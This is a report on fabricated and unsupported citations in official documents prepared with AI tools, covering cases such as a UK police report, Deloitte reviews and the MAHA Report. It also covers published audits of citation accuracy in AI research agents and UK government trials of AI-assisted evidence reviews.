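A rule that officers must verify anything produced by AI would have caught one error out of eight. A rule that every claim must have a citation might have caught more, since the force had the official Dutch reports, and a reader who turned to the right page would have found one assaulted driver and one man in a canal. It would have helped less with claims based on the video meeting, because nobody recorded the meeting and readers could not have checked a citation to it. The officer who attended took notes by hand, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes, and the surviving accounts differ. The force's own records give the number of officers in Amsterdam as about 2,000, which matches neither the figure in the report nor what the Dutch commanders told the inspectors.

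There is no evidence that the group had heard of the false West Ham match when it first advised against allowing away fans on 16 October, eight days before it received the written report. Cooke was satisfied that the oral briefing of 7 October contained no material inaccuracy beyond a discrepancy about burning flags. Some of the other errors reached the group's chair in the letter of 10 October, but Cooke found that the briefing of 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors. He adds that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. The report could also have mattered on 24 October, because the chair had said that the group would rely on it to reconsider the whole question.

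The force's leaders either did not know or did not say that AI was involved. The chief constable told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and he told a parliamentary committee the same on 6 January 2026. Rules that require officials to disclose AI use, like the Australian guidance described earlier, depend on the person signing a document knowing how others prepared it. Some of the material in the force's report had not passed through its intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

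In his letter, Cooke said that his views were preliminary and might change. His final report was to follow once inspectors had finished inspecting the West Midlands force and visited six others.

### Consultants and other agencies

Consultants wrote two of the other documents. Deloitte charged the Australian employment department about A$440,000 for a review, published in 2025, of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist, some attributed to scholars in his field. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte supplied a corrected version that October, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, though accounts of the sum differ.

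The department said the corrections did not change the review's recommendations. This might reassure readers, because it means the advice did not depend on the false references, but it also means readers could never have learned from those references why Deloitte gave that advice.

Deloitte wrote a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador for about C$1.6 million. In November 2025, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said that AI had not written the report, but that staff had used it selectively to support a small number of research citations. By this account, the AI helped find support for text that people had written, much like the systems that write first and search for sources later.

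The White House's "MAHA Report" of May 2025, a broad assessment of children's health led by US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had 522 footnotes in its first version. At least 21 of the links led to dead pages and several of the cited studies did not exist, according to a Washington Post review summarised by HealthDay. A dead link alone is weak evidence that a source was invented, because websites move their pages. But reporters also found that some of the web addresses contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds to references. The tag shows that someone used the software to find or format a source, though not that it wrote the surrounding argument.

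By one count, 26 of 492 footnotes published by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were faulty. At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft national policy on AI were false.

### How many references to check

Officials rarely have time to look up every source, so a natural compromise is to check a few at random. The South African draft shows how well that works. Suppose exactly six of its 67 references are false, and an official picks ten. The chance that the first is sound is 61 in 67. If it is, 60 of the remaining 66 are sound, and so on. The chance that all ten are sound is

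61/67 × 60/66 × 59/65 × … × 52/58 ≈ 0.36

so the official has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false reference. The same sum for ENISA, counting 26 faulty footnotes among 492, gives lower odds because the faults are more thinly spread.

| References checked | Chance of finding a fault, South Africa | Chance of finding a fault, ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 24% |
| 10 | 64% | 42% |
| 20 | 89% | 67% |
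| 30 | 98% | 81% |

The official would have needed to check 26 references in the South African draft, well over a third of the list, to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Checking any three of the seven articles cited in the American notices would have been enough to find one, since only two could be found as cited.

Finding one false reference doesn't show which others are false, but it should prompt someone to check the whole list. Sampling is least likely to catch a problem when only one reference is false. If that were true of the 67 here, checking ten would find it 15% of the time and checking 20 would find it 30% of the time. The policy might depend on that one reference, as with the pilot evaluation on the housing page, so it makes sense to check the sources behind the main conclusions first and sample from the rest.

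If officials only need to check that the references exist, though, sampling may not save enough time to be worthwhile. Checking all 67 at five minutes each would take about five and a half hours, which is not much for a national policy. Checking whether the sources support the claims takes longer, because someone has to read them. The calculation above also holds only if the checker recognises every false reference, and a hurried official might well accept an article with a similar title in another journal as a match.

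### Who found the errors

Outsiders exposed most of these errors, usually by simple means. Talmor looked up titles, and had reason to be thorough because the plaintiffs wanted the notices struck down. Rudge knew the literature well enough to doubt a book he had never heard of. The plaintiffs filed their brief 22 days after HHS published the notices, and reporters found the faults in the MAHA Report about a week after its release. The Newfoundland plan had been public for about six months before The Independent reported on it.

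The police report was not meant for the public, but someone leaked it. The Sunday Times obtained a copy and asked the Dutch police about some of the details. On 23 November 2025, a month after the group received the report, the newspaper reported that the Dutch police did not recognise those details. Tracing one of the errors to Copilot took inspectors with access to about 200 documents and 20 interviews, and they learned of Copilot's role from a member of the force.

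In each of these cases, the publishing body either did not review the document or failed to catch the errors. HHS required grantees to submit all their teaching materials for a medical accuracy review before using them, but its own notice contained faulty footnotes that a library search would have caught. Most official advice never reaches an opposing lawyer or a sceptical academic. A submission to a minister may have a dozen readers, all inside government and most of them short of time. If none of them looks up a fabricated source, it may never be discovered.

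Nobody can therefore work out from these cases how often official documents contain false sources. That would require a count of all the documents that officials prepared with AI, including the sound ones, and no government has published one. The shares of faulty sources within each document range from about 4% of footnotes with dead links in the MAHA Report to 71% of articles that Talmor could not find as cited. They can't replace that count because they measure different faults, several are minimums, and the documents attracted attention partly because they were bad.

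These cases probably also misrepresent which errors are common. A fabricated source makes a good news story because a reporter can prove the fault quickly and readers need no expertise to understand it. A real article about adults that is cited for a claim about adolescents attracts less interest, and a study left out of the document attracts even less. Both of these faults were found in the American case, but only because the plaintiffs had lawyers to read the articles and professionals who knew the field.

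The cases also do not always establish that AI was responsible. The evidence is good where someone admitted it, as Deloitte did in Australia, and fairly good where software left a tag in the text. For the American notices, the only evidence is the pattern of errors. Two untraceable articles and three that nearly match real ones, in a list of seven, look more like the work of a language model than of a careless official, but people misremembered journals, garbled titles and sometimes invented references before chatbots existed. HHS could explain how its staff compiled the footnotes, but it did not reply when the Washington Post asked for comment.

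## Audits of the citations AI systems produce

Audits can show how often AI systems produce bad citations, which the published cases could not. Researchers put the same questions to several systems and check all the citations in the answers. Most of the published audits used general or commercial questions rather than questions about official business, and they mostly tested models that companies have since replaced.

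### Whether the cited page exists

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) reports a very large check of this kind. The check covered only web addresses, which a program can test in bulk. One part used stored answers from ten models to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. In the other, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions written by experts in 32 fields, producing 168,021 addresses. All the systems could search the web.

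Their program requested each address. If the page failed to load, the program looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed. If there was no copy from any date, Rao and colleagues counted the address as fabricated. Five of the ten models show the range:

| System | Addresses that failed | Addresses counted as fabricated |
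|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The two "deep research" products are agents that search many times, read what they find and write a long report. They cite much more than an ordinary chatbot, so a similar error rate produces more bad links. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per question, about 15 of them fabricated, while OpenAI's gave 41, with one or two fabricated.

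All of GPT-4o's failed addresses were missing from the archive, as were those of three other OpenAI models. This is odd because a slightly out-of-date search engine should sometimes return pages that have since disappeared, but these models never cited one. Rao and colleagues suspect that the models composed addresses instead of copying them from search results, though they couldn't see inside the products to confirm it.

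Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. I would be more cautious, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that nobody archived counts as fabricated, which raises the rate.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a failed link that was not fabricated. A model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at a government address that had gone out of service months earlier.

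Failure rates also differed by field. On the expert questions, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses failed in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

Fabrication was far more common when models worked from memory. In 2023 Haman and Školník found that about two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed for them did not exist. They later tested ChatGPT's Deep Research feature and recommended it. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) compared eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 and found that the rate of invented legal citations did not fall consistently.

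### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues turned their test into a small program called urlhealth, which labels a web address as live, dead but archived, probably fabricated, or unknown. They gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro access to it for 435 of the expert questions. Claude and GPT-5.1 could call it while writing, and Gemini used it in a second pass. A model could check its citations, replace the bad ones and check again. Claude typically went through four rounds.

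In Rao and colleagues' headline count, the share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini. But their detailed results show that 2.4% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were either dead (0.6%) or probably fabricated (1.8%). A further 19.7% were unknown because the site blocked the program, required payment or took too long to respond. When the researchers opened 600 unknown addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, the total that failed was about 4.6% for GPT-5.1, 2.7% for Claude and 1.8% for Gemini.

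That is still a large improvement for 83 lines of code, but it depends on the model acting on the tool's results. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept returning addresses it had already flagged, and 48 fabricated addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

The tool tests only whether a web address opens, so a live page passes even if it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The tool also can't check a reference that gives only an author, a title and a journal, which is how many official documents cite research.

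### Why the figures for support disagree

Published scores for support range from below 50% to above 90%. According to Rao and colleagues, systems scored between 78% and 94% for citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 test of research agents, while the best system on DRACO, a 2026 test, scored 65% for citation quality. DeepResearch Bench reports the share of citations that support their statements, whereas DRACO marks each report against a list of criteria written for that task. A DRACO score of 65% therefore does not imply that 35% of the citations were wrong.

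*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a recommendation to a minister. Four research agents wrote reports on large American companies, each ending in advice to buy, hold or sell the shares. The agents followed templates taken from two professional firms' reports. GPT-5 split each report into separate claims, and GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the page cited for it. If the program couldn't read the page, GPT-4o searched for the source instead.

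Haque and colleagues also list the same four product families' scores on DeepResearch Bench, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench | Investment reports, firm A's template | Investment reports, firm B's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 69.6% | 45.0% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 53.2% | 40.6% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 75.6% | 81.0% |

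OpenAI's agent ranks last in the first column and first in the other two. A department that chose a product on either score alone could easily pick the wrong one for its purposes.

Part of the explanation is what counts as a failure. In the investment reports, a claim also fails if its link is dead, leads to a general page, or leads to one whose contents keep changing. Such links account for most of Gemini's drop between the two templates. When only the template changed and the companies and agent stayed the same, the share of its claims missing from the cited source fell from 17% to 12%, but the share that nobody could check rose from 13% to 43%.

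DeepResearch Bench, by contrast, assumes that the cited pages open. OpenAI's agent scored 78% on it, but Rao and colleagues found that 10.1% of the links in the agent's stored answers failed. If the 78% excludes those links, about 70% of the agent's citations both opened and supported the statement.

How often claims are supported also depends on the subject. Most claims in the investment reports were numerical, and in nearly every case numerical claims had support less often than descriptive ones. For Grok under the first template, 50% of numerical claims and 62% of descriptive claims had support. A policy briefing full of costs and caseloads may resemble these reports more than it does a general essay.

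Audit results also differ because some measures count uncited claims and others don't. In *DREAM* (2026), an open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored under 5 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely tied its claims to particular sources. Citation precision alone would not have revealed this problem. The same agent had the best factuality score of the three tested. Uncited statements do lower citation recall, which Liu and colleagues measured in 2023, so their 51.5% can't serve as a baseline for the 78–94%.

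Higher grades for report quality didn't mean better citations either. Gemini's reports received the highest overall quality grades of the four agents under both templates, but their claims often lacked checkable support. An official who judged the reports by how thorough they seemed would have favoured Gemini.

### A wrong date from a real page

In an example from Haque and colleagues, an AI-written report stated when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, had closed an investigation into Amazon. The report cited the right page, the CMA's *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*, but the date on that page is different.

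The CMA closed the case on 3 November 2023, when it accepted binding commitments from Amazon. The page contains other dates that a hurried reader or a model might confuse with that one. The investigation opened on 5 July 2022, a consultation on the commitments opened on 26 July 2023, and on 5 February 2024 the CMA approved a trustee to monitor Amazon's compliance. The timetable at the top lists the closure as "3 November" without a year. The year appears further down, and software that splits the page into chunks could easily separate the two. This shows how a system could make the mistake even when given the correct document, though it doesn't prove where the mistake came from.

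Most automatic checks would pass this citation because the address works, the source is the regulator, and the claim shares nearly all its words with the page. A reader would have to compare the dates to notice the problem.

A citation is hard to score when the source supports only part of the sentence. Suppose an AI system writes that Amazon offered commitments and that the CMA then closed the case, but gives the wrong month for the closure. The cited page supports the first half and contradicts the second, so two reasonable judges limited to yes or no might score the citation differently. *CompareDR* (2026), a test published in November, allows for this with separate grades for full support, partial support, contradiction and insufficient material. It also grades the truth of the claim separately from the citation, and the judge may not use a second source to make up for problems with the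 cited one. That rule matters because an official will usually open the source in the footnote, even if a better one exists.

### Whether it was the right source to cite

A cited source can exist and support the sentence but still be unreliable. In *Verified Misguidance*, published in May 2026, Seo and colleagues tried to measure this. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, websites where people answer each other's questions on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They put the questions to ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They downloaded the cited pages where they could, which left 761,495 citations to grade.

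They looked for what they call structural failures, in which the cited page is real and opens but misleads in at least one of three ways:

- The page's purpose conflicts with the question's. A factual question gets a page written to sell something. This happened in 5.1% of citations.
- The type of source is unsuitable for the subject. A blog may do for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. This happened in 27.1%.
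- The sentence misrepresents the page, usually by making a claim that the page doesn't contain. This happened in 30.6%.

Only 0.42% of citations failed in all three ways, which is what one would expect if the failures were unrelated (0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271). The failures mostly affected different citations, and the published figures imply that about 53% of citations had at least one. A check for accuracy alone would therefore have missed more than two-fifths of the faulty citations.

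Models that chose better sources often represented them less accurately. GPT-5 cited official institutions 42% of the time and unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations misrepresented the page. Claude Haiku misrepresented the page in only 12.3% of its citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable, often blogs. No model did well on both measures. Official documents may be harder to cite accurately because they are long and full of qualifications, whereas a blog post tends to state its claim in one sentence.

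The question of how much vitamin A is in fish oil shows how little of this is visible to a reader.

All ten models reached the same conclusion, so someone who read only the answers would have had no reason to prefer one to another. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately every time. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations misrepresented the page.

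Most models cited unsuitable sources nearly twice as often on medical, legal and financial questions, where bad advice does the most harm, as on other subjects. Answers with more than 20 citations misrepresented their sources somewhat less often than answers with five or fewer (28% against 34%), but used unsuitable sources more often (32% against 22%).

Larger and smaller models from the same company cited similar sources. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented 18% of its sources, compared with 34% for the version without reasoning, but its choice of sources was no better. Seo and colleagues think the company's search system largely determines which sources its models cite. This is plausible, but models from one company also share training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the search system. If Seo and colleagues are right, a department could gain more by controlling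 which collections its tool searches than by paying for a better model.

Seo and colleagues call all these rates lower bounds, because many of the pages they couldn't download were on forums. That argument works for unsuitable sources but less well for accuracy, because a program that downloads only part of a long page will make a faithful citation look unfaithful.

Their way of rating source types also fits public policy imperfectly. It rates official institutions highly, but the HHS grant notices with the untraceable footnotes were official documents on a medical subject. It would also give a high rating to a government's evaluation of its own scheme, even where an independent evaluation disagreed. A suitable-looking web address guarantees little about the contents, since a real page may be planted or machine-written. Rasheed and colleagues note that AI-fabricated papers already appear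 in Google Scholar.

### Whether software can judge support

Nearly all these figures depend on one model's assessment of another model's citations. Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and compared its assessments with those of three people on 200 examples for each task. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

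*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a judge that works on one set of citations will work on another. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 to label 160 claims and sources from four datasets that people had already labelled. The two models agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83, but only moderately with the people, at about 0.47. They matched the human label 93% and 88% of the time on short factual claims, but only 58% and 63% of the time on answers to experts' questions, which is not far above chance.

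These results count against a department having one company's model check another's work and trusting the result when they agree. On one dataset of answers from AI search engines, the models' agreement with each other was even higher, at 0.90, and they still diverged from the people. The people may sometimes have been wrong. Every method did badly on the experts' questions, which suggests that some of the claims were too unclear for anyone to label reliably.

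Cheaper checkers carry over from one dataset to another even less well. Ding and colleagues tested eight, scoring each by the probability that it would rank a supported claim above an unsupported one, so that 0.5 is guessing. A model trained to decide whether one text implies another scored 0.90 on short claims but 0.53 on long answers. A checker that compares the wording of the two texts scored 0.69 on the same short claims and 0.91 on the same long answers. Choosing the checker with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth was worse, on average, than using one checker throughout. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a scorer, had no such sharp drops and scored between 0.73 and 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and 15% of the items got no usable score.

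They recommend having people label a sample of the documents the checker will be used on, then choosing the checker that performs best on that sample. For a government department, this would mean labelling a few hundred claims from its own briefings.

A judge can also estimate the overall rate accurately but be unreliable on individual citations. Suppose that 80 out of 100 citations have support, and the judge passes 76 of those and 6 of the other 20. Its estimate of 82% is close to the true rate and adequate for comparing products. But an official who relies on it to clear a briefing will let through the 6 unsupported citations, and 4 of the 18 it flags will be supported.

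### Quotations and audit trails

One way to depend less on a judge is to make the system quote the passage it relies on. A program can then check whether those exact words are in the document, and the official can go straight to them.

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, to support each claim with the name of a document and a word-for-word passage from it. The models were much better at finding the document than the passage. When simply asked for quotations on biomedical questions, Qwen scored 58 out of 100 for choosing the right documents and 6 for choosing the right passages. Larger models may well do better, but the gap is a reason for caution about citations that give only a document's title.

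The researchers then used software to repair quotations that were nearly right. It replaced each one with the most similar passage in the document, provided that the two shared at least 70% of their distinct words. This raised Qwen's score for passages from 13 to 62 on general factual questions and from 6 to 24 on biomedical ones. However, a quotation can meet the 70% threshold and still contradict the passage that replaces it. "Grants did reduce evictions" and "grants did not reduce evictions" share four of their five distinct words, or 80%. The repaired quotation would be genuine, but an official would have to read it, not just check that it was there, to notice the "not".

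Yeginbergen and colleagues also found that 82% of the biomedical citations were to the first two of the five documents supplied. If the two later evaluations of arrears grants were supplied fourth and fifth, a system that cites this way might never quote them.

A genuine quotation can also mislead because it is out of date. The notes at the foot of the CMA's page on Amazon still state that the regulator will consider representations before it takes any decision, although it took the decision in 2023. A system could quote that line exactly, with a working link to the regulator's website, and leave an official believing that the case was still open.

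An audit trail, such as the graph that Rasheed and colleagues propose, also records the steps between the passage and the claim. They suggest measuring what share of claims can be traced back to a source, what share of citations imply the claim, and how many minutes an expert needs to verify each claim. The last measure seems especially useful for government, because officials skip checks that take too long. However, they report no trial of their proposal.

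*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) shows what such a trail can reveal in systems where one model coordinates several others that do the research. One sentence in a report stated that the accountancy firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The percentage was missing from the cited source because it came from two other documents that the research model had read but not cited. In another case, the coordinating model reworded a note and dropped its citation. In both cases, someone with only the finished report would see an unsupported claim and might suspect that the system had made it up. The trail shows that a source existed and which model failed to cite it.

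### Legal questions and newer models

Legal citations are a hard test for automatic checkers and are relevant to officials. *Who Checks the Citations?* used 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs in which researchers had inserted errors. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the passages that misrepresented a case. But it caught only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because page numbers for court decisions are often hard to get without paying.

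Some legal errors can survive even a perfect check that the source supports the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of the US deadline for appealing a civil case. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a limit of 30 days, but the next paragraph allows 60 days when the federal government is a party. If an AI system told a federal government lawyer "you have 30 days" and cited the first paragraph, the advice would be wrong, but the citation would pass a check that the source exists and quite possibly a check that it supports the claim. To catch the error, the checker has to know the facts of the case and determine which provision governs them. Much of the advice that officials receive correctly cites a general rule when an exception applies.

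No audit described here tests whether sources cited by the leading models of late 2026 exist or support the claims attached to them. The closest test, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026), included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. It asked models whether anyone had already studied a given research question and, in one version, required them to name a work that answered it. Models tended to present new questions as settled. Citing a real paper as the answer to a question it never addressed misapplies the source, so the problem persists, but the test doesn't measure how often citations in ordinary reports are bad.

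Newer models have probably improved unevenly. Fabricated addresses should be rarer where developers have added a check like urlhealth, which is easy to add and which a capable model can use. Accuracy may have improved with better reasoning, as it did for Perplexity. The choice of sources is less likely to have improved, because it barely changed between weaker and stronger models from the same company. None of these audits used questions from a minister's office or checked whether the cited evidence was a fair selection of what the system could have found.

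## Government trials of AI-assisted evidence reviews

An audit checks the sources in a finished answer. To learn what the answer left out, someone has to search for the evidence separately and compare the results. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a public policy research organisation, did this for two UK departments between January and March 2024.

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which two junior researchers separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. Both had worked at the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) for about two years and had the same brief, broad search terms and rules for including studies. One searched with Google and Google Scholar and wrote the review without AI. The other found papers with Elicit and Consensus, two AI research search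 tools, screened and summarised them with Claude 2, and used Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help with drafting.

| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidate studies | 23 | 16 |
| Choosing which to include | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time. Its author was 36 hours ahead when the first drafts were ready, but revision reduced that lead by almost nine hours. Choosing the studies took longer with AI, because the researcher working without it had already skimmed many of the papers while searching. The departments thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker, and reviewers found it repetitive and said it tended to present each insight in isolation. The reviewers seem to have known which draft was AI-assisted, so some of the criticism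 may reflect distrust of AI.

### Four studies in common

The finished human review drew on 20 studies and the AI-assisted review on 22, with only four in common. Egan and colleagues judged both lists credible, with reputable sources and clearly relevant titles. Every citation in either review could therefore have been sound, yet a department that commissioned only one could not have told from it that another reviewer with the same brief would choose mostly different evidence.

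Ecologists have a method that gives a rough idea of how much both reviews missed. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake probably holds many more fish. Treating the two reviews as two catches gives

20 × 22 / 4 = 110 suitable studies

The two reviews used 38 studies between them, which would leave about 72 that appeared in neither. The method assumes that every suitable study is equally likely to be chosen and that one researcher's choices don't affect the other's. Well-known papers are more likely to make both lists, which makes the estimate too low. But differences in how search tools rank papers make it too high. When BIT typed the same question into Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no paper in common. The estimate is also based on only four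 shared studies. With six, the estimated total would be 73, though each review would still have covered less than a third of them.

Suppose the evidence on rent support were like this, and each study had a one in five chance of making the list. A review would then have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of missing both later evaluations that found no effect on evictions.

Half of the studies in the AI-assisted review were about the UK, compared with a fifth in the human review, but 36% dated from 2000–09, compared with 5% in the human review. The brief was about the UK and recent technologies such as AI, so the AI-assisted review fitted it better on country and the human review fitted it better on date. A reader of either review could have noticed the dates and countries of the studies it included, but not which recent or UK studies it lacked.

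The two reviews differed less in their advice than in their evidence. Each identified six ways in which technology affects growth or productivity, and Egan and colleagues counted four of them as similar. Each also reached three conclusions, two of which were similar. This is fairly reassuring, but some of the matches are loose. Under "cost barriers", the human review explained that larger firms can more easily absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review explained that new technology can lower costs and help smaller firms enter a market. Both can be true, but a minister who read only the first might worry about large firms pulling ahead, and one who read only the second might expect the opposite.

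One pair of reviews is weak evidence about the effect of AI tools. The trial had no second pair in which both researchers worked without AI, and two such researchers might also have had only four studies in common. Egan and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the tools from differences between the researchers, and that the broad topic and short deadline probably reduced the overlap. They suggest repeating the comparison on many topics, or testing both methods against an agreed list of essential studies. But an official who receives a single review has the same problem whatever the main cause of the small overlap.

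Claude told the researcher that one study did not cover the UK, but a footnote showed that it did. The researcher caught the error by opening the paper. Otherwise the review might have left out a relevant study, and an auditor would have had no bad citation to find. Claude gave a yes or no for each paper, with written reasons. A department that kept these could at least show which papers it had rejected, but it would have no such record of papers that the search never returned.

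BIT also tried having AI do the whole review. It gave ChatGPT 4, connected to Consensus, a 350-word brief and asked it to go straight to conclusions. Egan and colleagues thought the conclusions were sensible but too general to act on. The newest study cited was from 2015, whereas four-fifths of the studies in the human review were from 2018 or later.

### The Foreign Office pilot

A larger but looser test took place in a research service that answers questions from Foreign Office officials, usually within one to two months. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten researchers who used three kinds of tool on 19 pieces of work between October 2024 and April 2025. Fifteen of these were rapid evidence reviews, each based on six days of desk research. The tools were a general chat assistant built on models such as GPT-4,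 a research assistant that searches academic papers and extracts information from them, and software for managing systematic reviews, which only one researcher reported on.

Researchers in the pilot weren't allowed to upload documents or use AI to write the reviews, so it mostly tested the tools as aids to searching and getting to know a subject. Nobody answered the same questions without the tools, so the pilot can't show how using them affected the evidence.

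The researchers commented on whether they could trace and confirm the sources of what a tool told them, which Avis and colleagues call verifiability. They also commented on speed. Avis and colleagues then sorted the comments:

| Tool and quality | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant, verifiability | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| Research assistant, verifiability | 33% | 56% | 11% |
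| Chat assistant, speed | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Research assistant, speed | 33% | 67% | 0% |

These percentages are based on eight comments about the chat assistant and nine about the research assistant, so "38%" means three comments. In this small sample, researchers liked the chat assistant better for speed but complained more about tracing its sources. One wrote that a "lack of transparency and limited sources" made its findings hard to use.

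The researchers rated how quickly a tool did its task compared with older methods, but nobody recorded how long they then spent checking the results. By the end, they mostly agreed that the tools were fast, with an average rating of 4 out of 5, but Avis and colleagues also report concerns about how long it took to engage with the tools. The pilot gave researchers extra time for critical reflection, which an official with a deadline that afternoon won't have.

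The researchers rated the tools "ideal" for four of the 19 pieces of work, "superficial" for 11, "tolerable" for one and of no use for three. The tools helped most at the start, when a researcher was new to a topic.

The research assistant tended to select well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North, though the pilot did not count the studies it missed. An answer to a diplomat's question about land disputes in northern Kenya could therefore be impeccably sourced but contain almost nothing by Kenyan researchers, whose work may be the most relevant and the least cited. The chat assistant had a different limit because it used only publicly accessible information.

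### A search tool at the Department for Business and Trade

*Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (Lamond, Illescue and Pawelek, 2025) describes DBT's prototype for the early stages of a rapid evidence assessment, a quick review of research on a policy question. The user types in a question and can limit the search to certain dates or to papers that are free to read. A language model suggests themes and a structure for the assessment. The software then searches large research catalogues such as OpenAlex, removes duplicates and any paper without a title or an abstract, and produces a table of recommended papers with links.

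The filter could make reviews somewhat less complete, because research catalogues may well list a government evaluation without an abstract. Such reports matter in policy work. In the BIT trial, 11 of the 42 entries on the two lists were published outside academic journals.

Selected analysts at DBT tested the prototype and gave very favourable feedback. One said it gave "a solid evidence base within minutes", and users felt its outline of an assessment was "always comprehensive". Lamond and colleagues publish no figures on accuracy, missed papers or checking time. The claim that DBT "has transformed" how it produces these assessments seems premature, because the prototype is still in testing.

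### What checking costs

The hours that BIT recorded give a rough estimate of how long thorough checking would take. Analysis took about 102 minutes per study without AI and 41 minutes with it, including the researcher's own spot checks. Reading the 22 studies in the AI-assisted review closely enough to bring the total to 102 minutes each would take another 22 hours, compared with the 27 hours the tools saved in all. Much of the saving came from reading less, so checking by reading the papers would use up most of it. Comparing a claim with a quoted passage is much quicker but reveals less about the rest of the study.

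Checking that a review is complete takes even longer. The researcher without AI spent 33 hours finding and choosing studies, so a department that repeated this work for every AI-assisted review would lose more time than it had gained. Running the question through a second search tool is faster. BIT's researcher did this with Consensus, which occasionally found papers that Elicit had missed. If both tools favour the same famous papers, however, the second would not find the obscure ones that the first had missed.

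For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior Australian public servants between November 2024 and January 2025. The interviewees said that staff need to be familiar with the content to examine what a tool produces, and one warned of "learned helplessness" where staff lack the analytical skills. Some agencies had people summarise public consultation responses alongside the AI and compared the results. This is a good check, but it uses much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

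Policy analysts outside government have also been cautious. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, a study published in May 2026, invited 554 analysts at 94 British think tanks to complete a survey and drew on eight interviews. It found that AI played a fairly minor role in their analysis, helping mostly with menial tasks and publication. Their biggest concern was that careless use would lower the quality of policy proposals. The effort of checking AI's work may be one reason they keep it to minor tasks, where a mistake does less harm, though they may also prefer to do the thinking themselves.

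Saving time on single tasks may not increase output. The Department for Business and Trade tested Microsoft's Copilot, and its *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (2025) lists summarising research and searching for information among the tasks that took less time. But Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports that the evaluation found no evidence that these savings raised productivity, and that participants noticed hallucinations. Time spent checking Copilot's output could explain part of the gap, but so could many other uses of the time saved.

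### How old the tools are

Government trials take a long time to reach the public:

| Trial | Ended | Results appeared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIT evidence reviews | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 months |
| Foreign Office pilot | April 2025 | May 2026 | 13 months |
| Copilot at the Department for Work and Pensions | March 2025 | February 2026 | 11 months |
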